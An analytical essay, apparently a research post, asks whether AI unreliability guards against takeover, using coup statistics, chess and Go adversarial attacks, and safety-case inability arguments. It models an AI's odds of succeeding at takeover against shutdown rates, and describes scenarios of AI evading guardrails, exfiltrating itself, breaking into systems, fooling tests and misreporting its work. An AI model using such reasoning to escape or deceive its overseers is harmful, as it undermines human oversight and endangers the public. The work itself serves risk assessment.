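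The studies do not yet show whether driverless cars or human drivers kill fewer people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−λm), which falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/λ. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death.

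The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In 2022 Waymo simulated past fatal crashes in Arizona and compared its software with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the road. The software avoided 75 per cent of the crashes, while the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent. So Waymo's advantage over a careful driver is probably much smaller than its advantage over the average driver.

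A fleet of self-driving cars can also fail all at once. When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in streets across the city. They could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but many first sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Human drivers handled the same junctions in different ways, some badly, but they did not all stop for the same reason.

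Even with these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets Waymo serves. We can infer little from this about language-model agents, because Waymo's system does one job, in areas the company has mapped, and can usually pull over when its confidence is low.

### Judgement and competition

Compared with people, agents do worst on tasks where success is hard to define. For one task in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer checks the answers, but they have no automatic way to check whether a research idea is promising.

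Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capability. For most employers, this standard is a better comparison than the performance of an outsider working under a time limit, though it reflects the needs of one small organisation.

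METR has also compared people and agents by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real gains, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Here too, agents tend to do well on small, cheap problems and fall behind people as the problems grow.

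No one has fairly compared AI agents with people on most of what a takeover would require. As Witkin points out, METR acknowledges that the tasks in its original study didn't involve cooperating or competing with other agents, and that few of them penalized mistakes. A person trying to seize power has to deal with other people and is penalized for mistakes.

Coups are somewhat similar to an AI takeover, and there is a human record of them. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts, of which 227, or about half, succeeded. That is a much lower success rate than pharmacists have, but people have still overthrown many governments. The true rate is probably lower, because plotters choose when to act and the count leaves out plots that collapsed before anyone acted. Most plotters also had soldiers on their side and needed to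 win over only one country.

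## When a small advantage is enough and when one mistake is fatal

How reliable an AI would have to be to take power depends on whether it could recover from its failures. If it could, as a pharmacist usually can after a mistake, it would only have to do slightly better than the people opposing it. But if a single failure would end its chances, as a failed coup usually does for the officers behind it, doing better than its opponents might be far from enough.

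### Contests with many rounds

Suppose two sides compete in a series of independent rounds, and whichever first gets N rounds ahead wins the whole contest. A side that wins each round with probability p wins the contest with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴺ)

Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, after two players who bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. (The voting rule in the Towers of Hanoi experiment follows the same formula, written differently.)

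A side that wins 55 per cent of rounds reaches a ten-round lead first about 88 per cent of the time, and a twenty-round lead first about 98 per cent of the time, even though it loses almost half the rounds. A smaller advantage needs a longer contest. At 51 per cent, the chance of reaching a ten-round lead first is only 60 per cent, and the chance rises to 98 per cent only if the winner must lead by a hundred rounds.

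An AI trying to gain control would probably not start level with humanity. If one player has a coins, the other has b, and r stands for (1 − p)/p, the first player wins everything with probability

(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ)

A player who starts with five of the 100 coins and has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round ends up with all the coins about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in a fair game. Most of the danger comes at the beginning, when the player has few coins. A player who starts with a single coin goes broke 82 per cent of the time despite having the better odds, while one who reaches 20 coins goes broke less than 2 per cent of the time.

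Real opponents learn, find allies and change the rules, so they don't keep losing at a constant rate. Long contests also take time. If one side wins 55 per cent of rounds, it takes 76 rounds on average for either side to get ten ahead. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that digital minds on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than people. That would let an AI fit in far more rounds of share trading, but it wouldn't make elections happen more often.

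### Plans that allow one attempt

If a plan has n steps that must all work, and each has an independent chance p of working, the plan's chance of success is pⁿ, regardless of how good anyone else is. An AI with an 8 per cent chance of carrying out such a plan will probably fail, even if any group of humans would have less than a 1 per cent chance.

An AI with an 8 per cent chance of success per attempt could still succeed by trying again, if failed attempts had no consequences for it. In ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. But if people shut the AI down after its first failure, the chance stays at 8 per cent. Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. If each failure leads to a shutdown with probability d, the chance of success within ten attempts is 0.08 × (1 − x¹⁰) / (1 − x), where x = 0.92 × (1 − d).

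| Chance that a failure leads to a shutdown | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 8% |

People would get most of the protection by responding to only half of the failures.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may be wrong in either direction. If the plan depends on a belief about how people will react, and that belief has an 8 per cent chance of being true, ten attempts at the same plan are no more likely to succeed than one. But shutting down one AI does not stop the others. If ten separately built systems each make one attempt, and people switch off only the system responsible for each failure, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 57 per cent.

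### Chess programs still make mistakes

Games offer a way to check this reasoning because people and programs have played many of them and recorded the results. Stockfish, a free chess program, is stronger than any human even on old hardware, according to its developers. In their tests, version 18 won four times as many pairs of games against version 17 as it lost. The programs play both games in a pair from the same opening and swap colours, so a perfect player could never lose a pair. Each version must therefore have made mistakes in every pair it lost. Version 18 is up to 46 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength, which corresponds to scoring about 57 per cent of the available game points.

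One bad move can lose a game of chess for either player. Chess programs beat people because people nearly always make the losing mistake first. So even when a single error is fatal, being more reliable than the opponent can be enough to win, provided that an error would be fatal to the opponent too. An AI's plan to seize power might be different, because the AI's own mistake could ruin the plan even if the people it was plotting against did nothing to stop it.

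### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a harder case for the idea that the stronger player wins. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing itself, was already far better than any professional when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

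This attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. When KataGo was not looking ahead, the attacker first learned to trick it into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. The researchers added a rule against such passes and trained the attacker again. It then learned a better attack, in which it made a small group of stones, got KataGo to form a ring around it, and surrounded the ring. KataGo lost more than 97 per cent of games at a superhuman setting, and still lost 72 per cent when it searched ten million positions before every move.

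The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses even to amateurs. These results are a problem for the premise that control goes to the more effective side, because there may be no single ranking of effectiveness.

A person can also learn the trick. *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, includes 15 that one of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, played against a leading bot on a public Go server, and he won 14 of them. He is a strong amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, and a beginner could not have done the same, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. The post adds that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until a move or two before it loses the ring, by which point it is far too late to save the stones.

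### Repairs that stopped only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker no longer won any games. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, using only 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and its win rate went back up to 92 per cent (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position.

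Tseng and colleagues tried two other repairs. In the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker beat it in 81 per cent of games at a moderate level of search. Deeper search reduced that attacker's success to 4 per cent. It helped less against the last attacker in the series, which still won 42 per cent of games at the deepest search they tested.

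For the other repair, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which works outwards from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The new program reached professional strength, but a retrained attacker beat it 78 per cent of the time with another version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

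*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture of the two networks did better, reducing the attack's success from 70 to 24 per cent, using positions from 24 of the original attacker's games. But every repair in the other study also worked against old attacks, and a newly trained attacker might find another weakness.

KataGo itself switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. In the update log on the KataGo training site, the developers describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but they report no test against ring attacks. Since the earlier transformer failed, the change of network alone is little reason for confidence.

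In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who created KataGo, described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". An AI better than people at almost everything might likewise have a weakness that people could exploit. But AI systems that people used for defense could have such weaknesses too, and a hostile AI might find them. In the same article, the computer scientist Huan Zhang warned against concluding that humans will keep important advantages over AI. He thought the main lesson was that nobody fully understands these systems.

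### What the Go attacks leave out

The attacker could play KataGo as often as it needed to, and losing did it no harm. Developers who test an AI before releasing it are in a similar position, because they can run copies of it under any conditions they like. People facing an AI that had already escaped their control would have much less opportunity to practise. So would the AI, since it could not rerun human society repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

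KataGo also doesn't learn during a match, so it will keep falling for the same trick, whereas a more general AI might change its approach after losing once. In Go, both players can also see the whole board, neither has allies, and the rules never change.

Go games also normally start even, but conflicts between people and an AI would not. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a series with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Before the series he had said it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

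Reports of the games describe ordinary play, with no sign of the ring trick. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and the commentator Park Jung-sang credited ten years of training with AI for the general improvement in human play. Shin thought KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it took no desperate risks when it was behind. So KataGo's caution, as well as Shin's strength, may help explain the result.

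The series suggests that a large enough head start can make up for inferior skill. People would have an enormous head start in a conflict with an AI, because they run the power stations, the chip factories and the armies, but they would have to avoid losing it through their own mistakes. In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly exceeded 99 per cent before he made a critical error in one corner and lost. In the second, he was repeatedly one misstep from losing his lead, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

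### Would early failures warn people?

Unreliable AI might give people time to prepare if a failed takeover exposes the AI that attempted it. The online critic who compared AI's likely blind spots to Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories argued that weaker AIs would try and fail long before any AI could defeat humanity. Each failure would lead to closer monitoring, more safety research and perhaps a ban, making takeover harder for the next AI. Humanity would stay in control if takeover became harder faster than AI improved. The critic added that AIs with different goals would be rivals, and one that expected a stronger rival soon might attack early, despite poor odds, because waiting would be worse.

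A reader replied that such an attack would make little difference. If the AI systems about to arrive were friendly, they would protect people anyway, and if they were hostile, a warning would help only if people acted extremely quickly. That seems too dismissive, because the first attempt might come years before one that could succeed, and what people did in those years would affect whether later systems were friendly.

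I would expect a bigger problem to be that the most dangerous systems give the fewest warnings.

An AI attempts something beyond its ability only if it misjudges its chances or has little to lose. Developers want agents that can tell when they are likely to fail, because such agents are more useful. Rabanser and colleagues found mixed progress towards this. As AIs get better at judging their chances, they should make fewer hopeless takeover attempts. People would then have fewer failed takeovers to learn from, though they would still see ordinary accidents.

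Frequent ordinary failures also make a real warning harder to recognise. Suppose companies record 1,000 serious failures of AI agents in a year, and in five of them the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. If investigators recognise 90 per cent of those five and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the other 995, they will have about 54 suspicious cases, of which only four or five are real. After a year of mostly false alarms, they may stop taking alarms seriously.

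Even when people recognise a warning, they may fix only the specific problem it revealed, as NORAD's engineers did in 1980 and KataGo's developers did in 2022. If a company trains an AI not to repeat one kind of bad behaviour, the AI may learn to avoid only that kind.

But the Go repairs did make attacks harder, and developers can also restrict what an AI can reach instead of retraining it, as Replit did with separate databases. Such restrictions are less likely to be superficial because they don't depend on understanding exactly what is wrong with the AI.

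Compounding errors are a problem for the defenders too. Even if people have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous attempt, they will probably miss at least one of 100. How much this matters depends on how much damage a missed attempt does. A government can recover from the theft of some money or the loss of a computer network, but perhaps not from the loss of its army.

### Losing control gradually

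A sudden takeover would need high absolute reliability, at least in the steps that the AI could neither rehearse nor undo. A gradual takeover would depend instead on how reliable AI is relative to people. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, distinguishes AI that destroys humanity rapidly from AI that comes to control the future by slowly accumulating power and resources. The gradual case does not require a plan. If an AI-run investment fund loses its clients' money, it closes, and the clients move to another fund, which may also use AI. Control passes to AI systems as long as they do better than people on average.

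Grace argues that if AI systems are only slightly more capable than people with good tools, loss of control will be slower and easier to prevent. As a simple model, suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows by a fraction g each year. They will control half of the world's wealth after ln 99 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 232 years if g is 2 per cent, 48 years if it is 10 per cent, and 11 years if it is 50 per cent. Governments could cancel a 2 per cent advantage with the kinds of measure Grace has in mind, such as a modest tax on AI or a subsidy for human work, but a 50 per cent advantage would be much harder to offset.

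The model assumes that AI systems keep what they earn. Grace points out that they probably won't receive wages, because they don't need pay as motivation, and that their human owners will keep the proceeds of their work. Employers may also prefer people, or simpler tools, to an AI whose values they cannot check. In direct competition, such as a trial, both sides can buy better AI, so brilliant AI prosecutors would face equally good AI defence lawyers. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would accumulate its own wealth. They are less reassuring about who makes decisions, because an owner can keep all of a company's profits while understanding less and less of how it is run.

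Mistakes could still interrupt a gradual loss of control, especially mistakes that many systems make at once. One bad investment affects one fund, but if thousands of funds using the same model failed on the same day, people might take back a whole class of decisions from AI. That would be fairly easy while they still had the staff and skills to make those decisions themselves. Later, the same failure might do more damage but prompt less change, because nobody would be left who knew how to do the work.

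## What this implies for risk assessment

A single reliability score would mislead a company deciding whether to release an AI system, because higher reliability makes some kinds of harm less likely and others more likely.

| Pathway to harm | What higher reliability changes | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An accident in a single use | The AI makes fewer mistakes | Falls |
| Accidents across all uses | People give the AI more work and check less of it | Can fall or rise |
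| A deliberate harmful plan | The AI gets more of the steps right | Rises |

The second pathway can easily cancel out the first. For example, a firm's agent might do 1,000 jobs a month and fail at 10 per cent of them. Staff check every job and catch 95 per cent of the failures, so five get through. A better agent fails only 1 per cent of the time, so the firm gives it 100,000 jobs a month and checks one in ten. The agent now fails 1,000 times a month. Staff catch about 95 of those failures and miss about 905.

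People use AI heavily before it is highly reliable. In October 2026, when OpenAI's agents still failed at many of their research tasks, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, according to OpenAI. In a company survey, the median researcher said they would trade 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. These users can check much of what they get back, so most failures do them little harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that work alone as a greater concern, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. It found that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not enough for high-stakes work.

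If most future failures are accidents, as Hägele and colleagues expect, the first two pathways matter most. The third matters only if an AI has a harmful aim, but it is the pathway where unreliability is supposed to protect us.

### How quickly the protection can disappear

If a harmful plan has 50 essential steps and the AI cannot recover from a mistake, the compounding formula, pⁿ, gives the AI's chance of completing it.

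| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many steps a takeover would need, and some would be much harder than others. But it shows that raising the success rate at each step from 95 to 99 per cent can remove most of the protection from unreliability.

Ord's half-life model gives a rough idea of how long that might take. If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its success rate at each step rises from 95 to 99 per cent when its half-life becomes about five times as long. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, that takes about ten months, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes about two years. OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly on real research tasks. Their success rates in March and October imply a doubling time of about seven and a half months, which would lengthen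 the two periods to about 18 months and three and a half years. Naam argues that the slower pace is more believable, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. Even at the slower pace, most of the protection in the example would be gone in a few years.

Obstacles that people build could last longer. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which includes a story about an AI called Sable. Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could make each of these steps harder, for instance with better security at AI companies and laboratories.

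Suppose defenders made five of the 50 steps so hard that the AI had only an even chance at each. If it succeeded 99 per cent of the time at the other steps, its chance of completing the plan would fall from 61 to 2 per cent. If it succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time at them, its chance would fall from 95 to 3 per cent, so greater general reliability would hardly help the AI. The example assumes that the AI can't find a way round the hard steps and doesn't get better at them, and a clever AI would try to do both.

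### Arguing that an AI is not yet able to do harm

Safety assessors often argue that a system is safe because it cannot yet do the harmful thing, whatever its aims. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and distinguishes it from arguments that people could control a capable system or that the system is trustworthy.

In their safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used an inability argument when they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Some of their findings about reliability support this judgment. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. An AI with these limits would be bad at carrying out a conspiracy. But the report put the figure at under ten minutes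 a year earlier, so the length of the tasks that agents could reliably complete had roughly tripled in a year.

Assessments of particular models use similar reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it considered whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage its developers' work or survive on its own outside their control. It argued that all three required much more than current systems could do, and that GPT-5 fell short by a reasonable margin. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 relied partly on the company being moderately confident that the model could not *reliably* carry out complicated sabotage without being caught.

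An inability argument lasts only as long as the margin behind it. If a dangerous task is M times as long as the longest task an AI can do, and that length doubles every D days, the argument expires after

D × log₂ M days

If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, an eightfold margin lasts about 13 months. If the human completion times used to calculate the horizon are off by a factor of 2.3, the margin could last anywhere from eight to 18 months. Nine months after METR evaluated GPT-5, the longest measured horizon was seven times as long as GPT-5's.

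Tests usually stop being able to rule out a dangerous capability before anyone shows that a model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies then had to argue that the safeguards were good enough, which needs different evidence from showing that a model is incapable.

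An inability argument can also be wrong when it is made. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Testers may also underestimate what a weak model can do with help. For example, someone who tested GPT-4.1 mini without the voting system would have concluded that it could never solve the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

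### A threshold that an unreliable AI can cross

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers the company watches for as its models improve, has an important threshold that is defined without reference to how often an AI fails. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress", is in the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic crosses it when AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automating research is a plausible cause.

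An agent that fails half the time could help a company reach this threshold, because failed experiments in AI research mostly waste computing time and researchers can keep the successes. Anthropic said in an early November filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Cotra's conclusion is based on a METR report that outsiders can only partly check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI development there was going about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outside assessors therefore know that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's work, but have much less evidence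 about how often the AI goes wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares see a deeper problem with relying on tests of weaker systems. They argue that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everybody, much as tests on Earth cannot fully prepare a spacecraft for Mars. Kraus replies that they don't explain why the divide between the two should be so sharp, and that if AI improves gradually, people could use each generation to help make the next one safe. That reply is stronger for a company that measures its models often than for one that finds out afterwards how capable they have become.

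### Delay and lasting protection

Unreliability may lower the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, or it may only postpone one. A risk estimate with an end date can make a delay look like a reduction. If unreliability delays the danger from 2060 to 2080, the estimated risk by 2070 falls, even though the danger is no smaller.

A delay lowers the eventual risk if people use the time to prepare well. Suppose their preparations halve the risk every five years. A two-year delay would remove about a quarter of the risk, and a 13-year delay about five-sixths. If the preparations achieve nothing, even a 50-year delay would leave the eventual risk unchanged, although 50 more years of safety would be worth having.

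Some evidence suggests that failures prompt people to prepare. OpenAI's records show that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and rose faster after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The increase in hours does not show how much progress the researchers made.

A delay caused by unreliability also differs from a deliberate pause, because companies go on building data centres and connecting AI to more of the economy while they wait for it to become dependable. Once dependable, AI could run as many more copies and have access to far more systems than if it had reached that point earlier. Defenders would have more computing power too, so the net effect is uncertain, and an assessor shouldn't count every year of delay as a gain.

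Unreliability would protect people permanently only if AI never became reliable enough at the steps a takeover requires. This is most plausible for steps that an AI can't rehearse. Yet about half of recorded coup attempts have succeeded, and the people who carried them out had ordinary human judgement, so the reliability required can't always be very high. AI could remain below that level permanently, but there is no sign of this in the trends so far.

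### Whether forecasters treat reliability as a bottleneck

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

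The AI Futures Project used to account explicitly for reliability in its forecasts. It forecast when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and based the date on METR's time horizons. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80-per-cent-success horizon he thought this would require from three years of human work to one. With the four-month doubling time he assumed, the change brings the date forward by only about six months.

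A stricter standard would matter more. With a constant hazard rate, an agent's 99 per cent horizon is about one twenty-second as long as its 80 per cent horizon. At the same doubling time, requiring 99 per cent success on the same year-long tasks would therefore push the date back by about 18 months, and requiring 99.9 per cent by about two and a half years. If growth continued at that rate, even a very demanding standard would delay the date by years rather than decades. However, the curves are unreliable so far from the data, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect slower progress.

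The project now prefers other measures, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. Its November forecast draws mainly on the speed of research at Anthropic, the time AI saves researchers, and the share of their tasks it can do. These measures reflect AI's mistakes only indirectly, since an agent that makes many mistakes saves its users less time.

Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, came closest to treating reliability as a bottleneck. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would limit automated coding. An agent might write excellent code but misjudge whether it works, or give a false account of what it had done, so someone would still have to check everything. Further gains in technical skill would then save little time. Halstead noted that past trends should already reflect this problem, but that progress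 could slow further if honesty and judgement improved more slowly than skill.

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

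Erdil's main reason is that he doubts AI systems could keep improving themselves very far with a fixed supply of chips and data, a process researchers call a software-only singularity. His main reason is not that AI makes too many mistakes, and he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

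Reliability may have mattered more to his earlier view. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* says he expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to transform the economy. It attributes much of his disagreement with another researcher to whether acting as an agent is far harder than specialised intelligence. This is weak evidence, because the person who posted the summary had not heard the podcast and could not vouch for it.

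The short forecasts may also overestimate how quickly AI will improve at work outside AI research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic's research has accelerated but argues that we can infer little from this about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon become an expert at everything else. It might lack data from other fields, or struggle with tasks where success is hard to define. Tadepalli thinks the second obstacle is plausible but is not sure of it. METR's results show that agents are weakest at tasks of that kind, and a takeover would involve many of them.

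The two sides disagree mostly about how far AI can accelerate its own development. A forecast that advanced AI is far off is therefore not evidence that machines are inherently too unreliable to be dangerous. Even if AI becomes good at research soon, it may still be unreliable at other tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He argues that a plan should work whether the crucial events come by the end of 2027 or later.

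### What an assessor should measure

Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 3,000 for a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent. The attempts should also cover the abilities relevant to the harm being assessed.

With fewer attempts, an agent's failure rate is less certain, so the rate a company should assume depends on what it wants to show. If an agent fails at three of 100 test steps, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. It would complete the 50-step plan 73 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 1 per cent of the time at the higher rate. A company should assume the higher rate if it wants to show that its agent is dependable, and the lower rate if it wants to show that the agent is too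 error-prone to be dangerous.

Counting failures doesn't show how bad the worst ones are. If 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $10 million, a test that records 100 failures will miss a $10 million failure about nine times in ten. Assessors can learn more by listing what the agent has permission to do and testing it on copies of the real systems, in situations where a mistake would be disastrous.

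Risk assessors should also give several copies of a system the same tasks and count how often the copies fail together. The test should include any AI that monitors the system. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to check other systems' outputs and emails for signs of malice, but a monitor with the same weaknesses as the system it watches would miss the cases that matter.

Testers can measure recovery by planting an error, such as a wrong number in a file, and recording whether the agent notices and repairs it before the error does damage. An agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right completes the 50-step plan 8 per cent of the time if it never recovers from mistakes. This rises to 28 per cent if it repairs half its mistakes in time, and to 78 per cent if it repairs nine in ten. An inability argument based only on how often an agent makes mistakes could therefore be badly wrong.

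The last measurement is how the AI performs against the people and systems that would try to stop it. An AI company could have its model attack a copy of the company's network while its security staff defend the copy with their usual AI tools. The company would record how often the attacks succeeded and how long the staff took to notice them. Kraus expects there may be billions of capable AI agents in the world by the time a superintelligence appears, many of them on the defenders' side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such agents to side with one another, so some exercises should include AI defenders that secretly help the attacker. A new model on either side can change the result, so the company would have to repeat the exercise before each release.
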